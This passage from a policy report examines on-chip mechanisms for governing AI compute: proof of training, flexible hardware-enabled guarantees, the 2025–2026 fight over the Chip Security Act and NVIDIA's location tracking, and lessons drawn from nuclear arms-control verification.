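A more ambitious idea, proof of training, would show how a company produced a particular model. During training, the chip's firmware saves occasional snapshots of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and records a hash of each. An inspector can later rerun the steps between two snapshots and check that they produce the second from the first. To do this, the inspector needs access to the weights, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. One proposed solution is to rerun the steps on a neutral computer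 cluster that both sides trust, though rival states might struggle to agree on one. Ansari still classes the protocols as research.

### A processor that guards the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, combine reporting with optional enforcement. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, sets out the design. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip would pass through a second, "guarantee" processor. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the chip, the guarantee processor and the memory.

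Suppose two states agree to limit the number of operations used to train any one model, and one wants to prove that it has complied. The guarantee processors in its data centre would count the operations on their own chips and exchange signed, encrypted totals. They would then issue one signed statement that training had stayed under the limit. The other state would learn this, but not the exact total or how the model works. The same hardware could check a chip's location or confirm that a model had gone through a particular safety test.

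If the parties wanted enforcement, they could load rules that the guarantee processor applies itself, such as one that stops a training run when it exceeds the limit.

The enclosure is meant to stop an owner from bypassing these mechanisms with physical tools. If sensors detect an intrusion, the device erases its secret keys, so it can no longer sign reports. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The designers want to keep this response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

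Petrie and Aarne explain that the protection a chip needs depends on whether a claim concerns its past or future use. For a report about past use, it may be enough that inspectors would notice tampering with a large number of devices. A promise about future use needs stronger protection, because a state that has decided to break an agreement openly may not care whether inspectors notice. In that case, the chip has to become useless before anyone can remove the controls.

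The proposal keeps the self-destruct function out of remote reach, but remote control could still be possible. It suggests that the guarantee processor might block the chip unless firmware updates arrived at regular intervals, for instance every three months. These updates would fix security flaws and change the rules when necessary. They would also work as an operating licence, since whoever signs them could stop the chip by withholding the next one.

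The guarantee processor could see everything the AI chip sends or receives, so the buyer also has to be sure that it will reveal only the agreed conclusions. The designers propose to publish the design and let third parties verify it. Petrie and Aarne's requirements include having no backdoors for surveillance or control, being compatible with cooling systems, and raising few false alarms. Their rough guess is that a cost increase of 1 to 2% would be acceptable in typical cases, and 5% if regulations required the system. Ansari notes that nobody has yet published how much the extra processor would slow the chip by handling all its traffic.

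Petrie and Aarne estimate that building the system into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the moment a manufacturer starts. That includes one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the new chips displace older ones in the most advanced AI work. They had hoped for a system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, so they pay particular attention to faster options. One is to replace the network card, which already handles a chip's outside traffic, with a version that contains the guarantee processor. Using only firmware or software would be faster still, but would have to rely on whatever physical protection the chip already has.

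### How ready the mechanisms are

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 governance mechanisms on a scale from deployable to speculative. Seven are for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Some are administrative and need no changes to chips.

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| On-site inspection; export controls | Deployable now |
| Location checks in software; chip registries | Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research |
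| Location checks built into hardware with strong tamper resistance | Needs research and development |
| Counting operations on the chip; proof of training; flexHEG reports | Needs research and development |
| Operating licences enforced by hardware; off-switches | Needs research and development |
| Remote shutdown | Needs research and development; politically speculative |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

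Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough. These governance schemes depend on advanced chips being made in only a few countries, and new manufacturers may emerge elsewhere in the meantime. Ansari based the ratings on published work rather than new tests, so they are best read as a guide to what researchers have publicly demonstrated. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

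Physical attacks have already undermined commercial attestation. How much this matters depends on the attacker. Ansari expects that companies trying to avoid rules will rely mostly on firmware flaws, which existing techniques can largely address. Well-funded groups might disturb a chip's voltage or infer its keys from its power consumption. A state could open individual chips and edit their circuits, but doing this to thousands would be impractical. It would gain far more by planting a flaw in the design or at the factory, because every chip in the production run would then contain it.

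For this reason Ansari argues for tamper-evident hardware, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections. Tamper-evident designs suit agreements between states that admit inspectors better than they suit export controls.

### Clipper, the TPM and the new proposals

The table compares the older schemes with the new ones on the four questions about control. The answers for licences and flexHEGs describe proposals, which a government or manufacturer could still change.

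| Scheme | Who holds the keys? | Who can inspect the design? | Who can switch it off? | Whom does the rule bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper Chip | Two US agencies held the parts of each unit key | Only people with security clearance could see the cipher and the LEAF method | Nobody officially, though Blaze found a way around it; buyers could choose another product | Everyone who used the chip, including foreign buyers |
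| TPM | The chip keeps its private keys; its manufacturer certifies it | Anyone can read the specification, but not necessarily the chip's internal design | The owner, if the computer's manufacturer allows it | Anyone who needs a service that demands attestation |
| Location verification | The chip keeps its private key; its designer certifies it and signs the firmware | Anyone can study the method; the designer decides how much of the firmware to publish | The owner can refuse to answer, but may face an investigation | Mainly buyers of exported chips |
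| Operating licences | The issuer holds the key that signs licences | The designer decides | Only the issuer, by granting a licence without a limit | Whoever needs the chip to keep running |
| Verified reporting, including flexHEGs | The chip or guarantee processor keeps the reporting key; the parties choose who signs rule changes | Anyone, if the designers publish flexHEGs as planned | The owner can stop reporting, but only those who sign the rules can lift an enforced one | Developers who make a commitment, or whom a law or treaty covers |

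The comparison with Clipper fits operating licences best. Foreign users of Clipper would have depended on American agencies to protect their keys, and a foreign data centre with licensed chips would depend on the issuer's government to let it keep working. Both schemes also create a central target. Clipper's escrowed keys could have let a thief decrypt private calls, whereas a stolen licensing key could unlock chips but not reveal anything on them. The greater danger with licences is that one successful attack on the issuer could eventually stop chips in many countries.

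FlexHEGs also resemble Clipper in that the guarantee processor can see confidential data. A flexHEG following its published design would not release anything comparable to Clipper's LEAF, but a dishonest firmware update might make it do so. Control over updates is therefore as sensitive for a flexHEG as custody of the escrowed keys was for Clipper.

Location checks are mostly unlike Clipper. The verifier needs only the chip's public key, which cannot decrypt data or forge a reply, so nobody has to build a store of secret keys like the one that made Clipper dangerous. Someone who broke into the verifier's records would learn roughly where the chips are, which could be sensitive for a military data centre, but not what the chips were computing.

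A location check has much more in common with the TPM, because it is a form of remote attestation with a timer. The dispute over owner override therefore applies to it too.

The CAIS Action Fund argues that location checks differ from Clipper in three ways: they need no new hardware, they cannot read data, and companies would run them openly instead of the government running them in secret. The second reason is the most convincing. The first does little to show that the checks are safe, since later updates could change what they do. The third depends on law rather than technology, because a government that lets companies run the checks today could demand direct access later.

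## The fight over tracking exported AI chips, 2025–2026

The CAIS Action Fund made these comparisons to defend the Chip Security Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in Congress in May 2025. The bill would require companies to verify that advanced AI chips sold abroad stay where the US government has allowed them to be. Within three months, a Chinese regulator cited such proposals as grounds for suspecting a chip already on sale in China. At that point, Congress had not voted on the bill, and NVIDIA had not announced any location software.

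### The bill of May 2025

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who designed computer chips during an earlier career in physics, began with a more ambitious plan. Reuters reported that he wanted regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for stopping unlicensed ones from starting up. Foster said the tracking technology was readily available and that NVIDIA's chips already contained much of it, and independent experts told Reuters the same.

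The bill that Foster and seven other House members introduced on 15 May required only the first part of this plan. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), chipmakers would have to equip a chip with location-verification technology before exporting it. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsored the Senate version.

The original House text of the *Chip Security Act* (2025), from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly, as any software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism. It also offers foreign buyers the prospect of larger shipments to more countries, because the sponsors reasoned that the government could relax some export controls if such mechanisms helped to detect smuggling.

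Companies would have had 180 days after enactment to comply. They would also have had to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place or that someone had tampered with its mechanism. Commerce would then study whether to require stronger mechanisms. The bill did not require a kill switch, but the Senate version told officials to consider one, because its study included ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out.

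NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disputed the need to track exported chips. The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* reported that he had just told journalists there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China.

### The H20 summons

The White House added its support in July, when its AI Action Plan called on the government to explore using location features to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

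On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to stay within American export limits. The regulator told NVIDIA to explain the risks and submit supporting documents.

The regulator's notice gave two grounds for suspicion. American legislators had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had supposedly revealed that the technology for tracking NVIDIA's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The notice included no test results, identified no suspicious function, and gave no example of an H20 that had reported its location or been shut down remotely.

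This was weak evidence about the H20. A bill that might apply to future exports is not evidence about chips that customers have already installed. The claim about the experts shows at most what NVIDIA could build, though the regulator had some grounds for that narrower claim. Foster and the experts in the Reuters report had said publicly that much of the tracking technology was already in the chips. NVIDIA also signs its chips' firmware, so it could add a location check through an update. The evidence for remote shutdown was weaker. Foster had proposed stopping unlicensed chips from starting up, but that proposal does not show that the H20 had such a function.

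To persuade Congress, American supporters of tracking had to argue that it was cheap and nearly ready, but to a suspicious buyer this sounded like an admission that the chips could already be tracked.

NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control. It repeated this in August in a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, but gave no technical evidence either time. It probably could not quickly offer more than a denial, because outsiders could not fully inspect its closed design.

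Transformer thought the tracking legislation appeared to have fuelled the Chinese concerns. It is unclear whether the regulator was sincerely worried or wanted a respectable reason to steer buyers towards Chinese chips. Either way, the American proposals were useful to it because it could quote them without finding a fault in the H20.

Any effect on sales is hard to separate from China's wider effort to replace foreign chips. The suspicion also did not stop China from approving purchases of the more powerful H200 in January 2026, while the bill was still before Congress. But NVIDIA had already had to defend a product on the market against suspicions about a function that had only been proposed. Dropping the bill might not have eased those suspicions much, since Congress could introduce another.

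### NVIDIA's argument from Clipper

In its August statement, NVIDIA claimed that researchers found flaws in the Clipper Chip "that could allow malicious parties to tamper with the software", that the system created central weaknesses an enemy could exploit, and that the mere existence of government access made users lose confidence.

NVIDIA's first claim is wrong about the best-known flaw, because Matt Blaze's forgery blocked the government's access without letting attackers read or alter anyone's messages. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy makes a similar mistake when it writes that the flaw allowed unauthorized access through the backdoor. NVIDIA's other two claims, about the central target and the loss of trust, are much better supported.

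Those two claims are strong objections to a kill switch, which NVIDIA compared to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. They are weaker objections to a location check, which needs no store of secret keys and cannot stop a chip. Transformer noted that neither the bill nor checks based on reply times required the features NVIDIA denounced. It thought NVIDIA treated backdoors and tracking as the same problem because either could damage overseas customers' trust in it. That commercial worry is reasonable, but it does not make tracking as dangerous as a backdoor.

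NVIDIA also wrote that it had always supported open software for monitoring and diagnosing chips, as long as the user knew about it and consented. The CAIS Action Fund cited this statement against the company, arguing that a location check in software under the owner's control would meet NVIDIA's own standard.

### What the industry groups objected to

Trade associations focused on whether tracking would work. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including NVIDIA, wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee with TechNet and other groups. Transformer reports that they called the requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before Congress legislated. They also pointed out that many data centres are "air-gapped", meaning they are not connected to outside networks, so their chips could not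 respond to a remote server.

The CAIS Action Fund replied that the bill allowed on-site audits and company certifications for such places. It was more critical of the trade associations' demand that someone first validate the technology "at a global deployment scale", because companies could then oppose deployment and cite the lack of deployment as a reason to wait. It also suspected a financial motive, since a chip company earns money from a sale wherever the chip ends up.

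This reply is a stronger argument against requiring global validation than against testing in general. The H100 prototypes do not show how often honest data centres would fail the check, and a false alarm could lead to an investigation of a foreign customer. A trial with a few willing cloud companies in several countries could measure the false-alarm rate without a worldwide system.

Cost is a weaker objection. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Renting capacity from existing cloud providers, as the H100 demonstration did, could cost less. The CAIS Action Fund values the chips smuggled to China in 2024 at $5 billion to $7 billion. The highest estimate of the system's annual cost is about 0.25% of the lower figure.

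The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned that an attacker who found a weakness in the mechanism might learn where sensitive American and allied chips were, or disrupt them. It added that old chips might keep their flaws after manufacturers had fixed newer ones. The Center also said the mechanism would need extra components and power, which could slow AI development and make American chips less attractive abroad.

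Much of this depends on the mechanism, since a software check based on reply times needs no new components, while an operating licence enforced in hardware probably would. The Center also went further than the bill when it said manufacturers would "in effect" install a kill switch, because the bill ordered only a study. But the Center's warning about attackers applies even to simple software. The CAIS Action Fund answered that a location check would reuse the attestation system already in NVIDIA's chips. Reusing it reduces the amount of new code, but that code could still contain a mistake.

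The two sides also disagreed about how tracking would affect foreign sales. The Information Technology Industry Council, another trade association, argued that it could make American chip companies less competitive. Supporters expected it to increase exports, because officials who could check where chips were would be more willing to license large shipments. Both effects are plausible, since the checks may reassure the officials who issue licences but worry customers. The balance probably varies by country, and buyers with a good alternative have less reason to accept the checks.

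### The version of March 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to WTFVote's online record of the bill, *Chip Security Act*. The revision addressed several of the industry's complaints. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the revised bill's main provisions and compares its deadlines with those of the original. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, wants faster action and thinks industry pressure caused the delays.

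| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Companies must report suspected diversion or tampering | 180 days after enactment | Final rule within 1 year of enactment |
| Commerce finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Compulsory | Optional, within 2 years of finishing the assessment |

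If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic requirement could start as late as December 2027 and any stronger one as late as December 2030, though Commerce could move faster.

The new definition still covers software, firmware, hardware and physical mechanisms, but it adds a list of examples. Some, such as periodic on-site audits and certifications by US-headquartered companies, had already appeared in a July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee. The list also includes signals that reveal a chip's location. According to Rehman, Commerce chooses among about four options, any one of which is enough.

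The "tracking bill" could therefore become law without requiring any chip to reveal its location, because Commerce could decide that periodic inspections were sufficient. Rehman objects that periodic inspections need not be unannounced, so a smuggler might have time to hide the evidence, and points out that nuclear inspectors make surprise visits for this reason. The CSET cost comparison is another reason not to rely on inspections alone.

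The argument about feasibility matters legally because, under the March text, companies must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. If Commerce agreed with the industry that location signals were unproven on that day, it would have a reason to choose audits or certifications instead.

The revised bill also gives the government more information than its supporters suggest. The CAIS Action Fund says companies would keep the location data and notify the government only after confirming a diversion. But the March text would require companies to report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had *not* been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. A long network fault might therefore lead to a report even if no chip had been diverted. Another clause allows Commerce to keep a record of the location and end user of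 every exported advanced chip. Rehman would make this record compulsory because it could help verify a future treaty, but a foreign government might dislike it for the same reason it dislikes tracking.

The CAIS Action Fund quotes a clause saying that the bill may not be interpreted as requiring mechanisms "that may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip. The examples given are kill switches and geofencing, which stops a device from working outside a permitted area. The group describes the clause as prohibiting such mechanisms, and even as explicitly banning backdoors like Clipper's.

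The clause only prevents officials from using this law to demand a kill switch. It does not stop a company from building one or prevent another law from requiring one. It also contains nothing about access to data. Clipper's access function let officials listen to calls without impairing the phone, so a ban on hindering a chip's functionality would not obviously cover a similar function. A foreign buyer who wanted protection from data access would need a separate clause forbidding it.

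In May 2026, Congress's budget office, CBO (2026), listed on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. It expected the cost to private companies to stay below the threshold federal law sets for expensive mandates. FDD Action (2026), a national-security advocacy group, supported the bill as a way to make existing export controls more effective.

### From optional software to a condition of supply

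In December 2025 NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and is close to what the bill's supporters wanted. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, says NVIDIA confirmed that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling.

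The Semiconductor Industry Association still described the bill's tracking requirements in March 2026 as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said in an interview on 12 November that NVIDIA's representatives had reacted to the proposed measures in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm this.

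Foster helped lead the bill, so his recollection of a private conversation is not strong evidence on its own, but it fits an earlier NVIDIA statement, quoted by the CAIS Action Fund, that location verification in software was "technically feasible to develop". NVIDIA and its trade association may have meant different things by "feasible". Writing the software is much easier than making it work reliably worldwide against people trying to deceive it.

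NVIDIA's next step is better evidence than either side's statements. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free and that NVIDIA presented the requirement as a way to combat possible smuggling. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the tool uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are in authorized places, and that it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

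A company already runs the tool on this scale, so it is hard to argue that location software is infeasible. The figure does not measure the tool's accuracy or its resistance to tampering by owners. Customers who enrol their chips are also unlikely to be hiding them. The tool will be most useful if NVIDIA notices when an enrolled chip stops reporting and finds out why.

The announcement also weakened the distinction NVIDIA had drawn in August 2025 between hardware controls and optional software under the user's control. A neocloud can still refuse the software, but it may then lose access to NVIDIA's chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report of a similar rule that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to become official partners. Seth Schoen had made the same objection to the TPM's opt-in policy, that users who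 refused could lose access.

It is still unclear how strict the requirement will be. 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) notes that NVIDIA did not say when the requirement will start or whether customers must install the tool on older equipment. NVIDIA will also keep visiting customers after delivery to check that chips are still where they should be. Its new compliance chief will report to Huang and the board, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026).

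### The defence bill

In July 2026, reports emerged that the Senate would add the Chip Security Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. This gave the act a route through Congress, which has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The Senate was also due to add the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales, and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment.

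Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports that a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the plan and accused the United States of turning trade and technology into weapons. His reported statement was about blocked companies and disrupted supply chains, whereas the internet regulator had complained about backdoors a year earlier. The combined bills would verify where some chips were and stop China from buying others, which made it harder for China to treat location checks as a separate, more limited measure.

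The bills gained new momentum in November, when Jensen Huang resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive over an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA reinstated him 11 days later. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, writes that US intelligence officials reportedly suspect Alice Huang of connections to Chinese intelligence.

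He appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December and abandoned his earlier position on smuggling. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the chairman, Senator Tim Scott. He maintained that NVIDIA had complied with export controls.

Scott also complained that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Location checks cannot detect such use. The Commerce Department has issued separate rules on remote access, which NVIDIA says it will apply worldwide.

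Scott signalled support for the chip measures for the first time on the day of the hearing (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His approval was the last one needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills in the defense bill. One of the three would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as NVIDIA's Blackwell for at least 18 months.

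On 4 December the leaders had still not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, estimated a chance as high as 65% that at least a couple of the measures would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Marketplace that President Trump would find the defence bill hard to veto because he wanted the military spending in it.

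Foster has already announced a stricter proposal for the new year. It would require licences to operate advanced AI chips, with a check before a chip could connect, reviving the part of his 2025 plan that the Chip Security Act left out. The proposal supports critics' prediction that tracking would lead to control. It also shows why a foreign buyer might not rely on the clause about kill switches, since Congress could keep that clause and still require a kill switch in a separate law.

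### Buyers outside China

Customers in other regions have said much less in public than the Chinese government, and NVIDIA's new requirement was only days old in early December. The practical effects are likely to appear first in Southeast Asia. Martin notes that the new measures matter especially to NVIDIA's business partners in Malaysia and Singapore, where the remote-access rules also apply. One of these partners, the Illinois company International Computer Concepts, opened its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia earlier in 2026.

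In Thailand, PostToday's *NVIDIA เตรียมปรับข้อบังคับชิป พร้อมติดตามตำแหน่งจากระยะไกล* (2026) raised possible effects on the country's data-centre industry and reported that NVIDIA was preparing a remote shutdown system. On the same day, the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 warned readers not to mistake Fleet Intelligence for such a system. The Chinese report is more consistent with the other accounts of the tool, which describe checks on a chip's identity and location. The Thai report may have been mistaken, but it shows how quickly people who had no part in designing a reporting function can come to see it as a kill switch.

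Early European coverage was calmer. *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026), a news report in the French trade publication Le Monde Informatique, presented the requirement as a measure against companies that evade American export restrictions. It does not show whether European cloud companies accept the tool.

The views of buyers in the Gulf are even harder to judge from public evidence. These buyers depend on American approval for the most advanced chips, so they might welcome checks that led to larger shipments, as the bill's sponsors hoped. But they would also have reason to keep any objections private while negotiating for supplies, so their silence is weak evidence of consent. Better evidence will come when contracts are up for renewal and buyers accept the software, negotiate limits on it or order chips from someone else.

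## What rival states would need in order to accept on-chip mechanisms

A cloud company in Malaysia may accept tracking software because it needs NVIDIA's chips and has no better supplier. A rival government has more to fear from the same software and is freer to refuse it. The government would want to know what a foreign mechanism does, who can change it and what the country would get in return before allowing it into its data centres. Nuclear arms inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades, because they need instruments that both a weapon's owner and the owner's rival can trust.

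### An instrument that both sides trust

Suppose a state declares that a sealed container holds more than an agreed mass of plutonium from a weapon. Another state's inspectors want to measure the plutonium, but the raw measurements could reveal how the weapon works. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) describes an instrument that keeps its measurements behind an "information barrier". The instrument compares them with the agreed threshold and displays only the result.

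The owner worries that the instrument will leak secrets, while the inspectors worry that someone has rigged it to give a false answer. Each side therefore wants to be the last to examine it in private. The three scientists, who worked at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, propose a procedure to satisfy both:

1. Experts from both states design the instrument together. Neither side may include a "black box", meaning a part that the other does not fully understand.
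2. The owner examines several identical copies and certifies that they are safe to use near its secrets.
3. The inspectors choose one copy at random for the measurement and at least one more to take home. Both sides seal the rest as spares.
4. The inspectors' own laboratory checks whether its copy matches the agreed design.
5. The two sides test the chosen copy together, then use it.

This makes rigging risky. Suppose the owner rigs five of ten copies, and the inspectors use one copy and take another back to their laboratory. The owner succeeds only if the copy they use is rigged and the one they take is sound. The chance of that is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28%, and no other number of rigged copies gives the owner better odds. The inspectors also have a 50% chance of taking a rigged copy back to their laboratory.

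The precedent is limited. MacArthur and colleagues say that an earlier project only partly demonstrated joint development, and that how random selection works in practice is poorly understood. They also assume that both states are committed to the agreement. According to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), US treaties with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have mainly limited delivery systems such as missiles and bombers, which are easier to monitor than warheads.

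AI chips would be harder still in most respects. An instrument for inspecting warheads stays outside the weapon and is used during a visit, whereas an on-chip mechanism stays inside the owner's machine for years and may receive updates. A warhead treaty might need a few dozen instruments, but millions of AI chips already exist. AI chips would be easier in one respect, because an inspector who walks through a data centre sees little beyond the building and its equipment, and so learns far less than someone who looks at a warhead.

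### A published design, and chips that match it

The experts who reviewed Skipjack in 1993 could vouch for the cipher but not for the sealed chip that contained it. NVIDIA had a similar problem in 2025, when it could only deny Chinese suspicions about the H20. If the design of a governance mechanism were public, foreign specialists could search it for faults themselves.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare two ways for rival states to get a design they would both trust. They could adapt open-source work such as OpenTitan, a public design for a root of trust, or design something new together. A new design would take longer, but each side would have to justify its choices to the other, which makes it harder to slip in a subtle weakness like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG. They think this matters most for the tamper-proof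 enclosure, because engineers have fewer ways to verify a physical defence than to verify software.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recommend a separate open-source security processor, partly because outsiders can audit it more easily than a block inside a proprietary AI chip. NVIDIA could then keep the rest of its design secret. However, someone might intercept AI chips before the factory joins them to their security processors. To prevent this, the maker would have to pair the two cryptographically so that neither works alone.

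Publishing a chip's design would not prove that the finished chip matches it. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, know of no way to image the tens of billions of transistors in a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it, or to prove that two chips are identical. Taking one chip apart therefore does not show whether another is sound. Watching the chips during production would help, but they expect chip firms and their governments to resist for fear of losing trade secrets. Specialists can reliably image simpler chips made with older methods. This is another argument for a separate security processor, although one made this way would be slower.

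Random inspection offers a partial answer. Let f be the share of chips with a fault and n the number that inspectors examine. The chance that one chip is sound is 1 − f, so the chance that all n are sound is (1 − f)^n, and the chance of finding at least one faulty chip is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the chips in a shipment are faulty and inspectors examine 300 at random, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one faulty chip. The size of the shipment hardly matters, so 300 chips would be enough for a shipment of 100,000 or a million.

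| Share of chips with the fault | Chance of finding one among 300 | Chips to examine for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

The formula assumes that inspectors recognise the fault when they see it. If they recognise it in only one in ten faulty chips, the 95% in the first row falls to 26%. If they cannot recognise it at all, examining more chips does not help.

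Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in every thousand. At that rate, inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 of them, but only a 1% chance if there were ten. Sampling therefore works best against cheating that needs many altered chips, such as secretly training a large model. It is much weaker when one altered chip is enough, which Aarne and Petrie point out may be the case for stealing a powerful model.

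They therefore add other safeguards. Representatives of each bloc would watch the factory, and someone other than the manufacturer would test every security processor. The finished devices would go to customers at random, so that a saboteur could not arrange to buy the compromised batch. These safeguards would be expensive and would require the kind of factory access that Harack and colleagues expect companies to oppose.

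### A function that stays narrow

A buyer who has checked today's firmware still has to worry about the next version, and about later laws that might demand a kill switch. The nuclear designers address this kind of worry by building instruments with as few functions as possible. A comparable circuit on an AI chip might sign a reply to a location check or a count of operations, but have no connection to anything that could stop the chip or read its memory. If the manufacturer fixed that limit in the silicon, no later update or law could remove it from chips already sold.

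The drawback is that nobody could repair the circuit either. If someone found a serious flaw, the parties would have to replace the hardware or accept the weakness. The rules might also become outdated as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing power. FlexHEGs, with their programmable guarantee processors, avoid this problem by accepting signed updates, but the updates bring back the buyer's original worry.

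Two compromises would limit what updates can do. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting every chip return permanently to a minimal set of rules, such as a cap on how many chips can work together, though this would be technically difficult in early versions. Aarne and Petrie also describe a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. The simplest way to build one is to leave updates optional, so that owners install only those that give them more freedom. A ratchet would reassure owners, but it would stop the parties from tightening the rules when a new danger appeared.

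A fixed reporting function looks more acceptable than a programmable one for a first agreement between rivals. It would do less and might need replacing within a few years, but a foreign government could decide once whether to trust it, instead of reconsidering after every update.

### Reports that reveal little

Clipper gave officials more than they needed for any one investigation, because a single unit key could decrypt every call a chip had ever encrypted. A better mechanism would reveal only the answer to one agreed question. The warhead instrument gives a yes or no, and a flexHEG could likewise report whether training stayed within a limit.

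Warhead researchers have also borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving one fact about an object without revealing anything else. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Nuclear Science* describes a proposal to send neutrons through a warhead and a reference warhead side by side, so that inspectors could compare the two without learning the design.

Owners would also want some control over what information leaves the building. In the scheme that Petrie and colleagues propose, the owner must review and approve any information before it leaves. The owner could compile the mechanism's firmware from public source code and run the chips on a network with no outside connection. Unlike the owner override that Seth Schoen proposed for the TPM, this scheme would let the owner withhold a report but not falsify it.

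The main difficulty is that secrecy also makes cheating harder to detect. MacArthur and colleagues observe that the barrier hiding a weapon's secrets from inspectors also hides evidence they could use to confirm the owner's declaration. When a report contains less information, its reader has to rely more on the hardware that produced it.

Even a brief report can reveal too much, because the location of a military chip may itself be secret. Harack and colleagues suggest that a state could instead take public responsibility for certain chips without saying where they are, and account for them in other ways, such as inspections at the rival's request. This would keep the military site secret until an inspector asked to visit it.

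### National algorithms and a root of trust from each side

China responded to the foreign TPM by building its own module, the TCM, and TPM 2.0 later added support for Chinese algorithms to the international standard. An AI chip could likewise sign the same report twice, once with an international algorithm and once with China's SM2. The extra circuitry and testing would add some cost, but the approach is familiar.

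Deciding who vouches for the signing key is much harder. A Chinese certificate would reassure China about the chips in its own data centres, but the United States would fear that Chinese authorities had certified a rigged chip. China would have the same fear about an American certificate. An arms agreement is meant to convince the other state, but a national root of trust reassures only the state that controls it.

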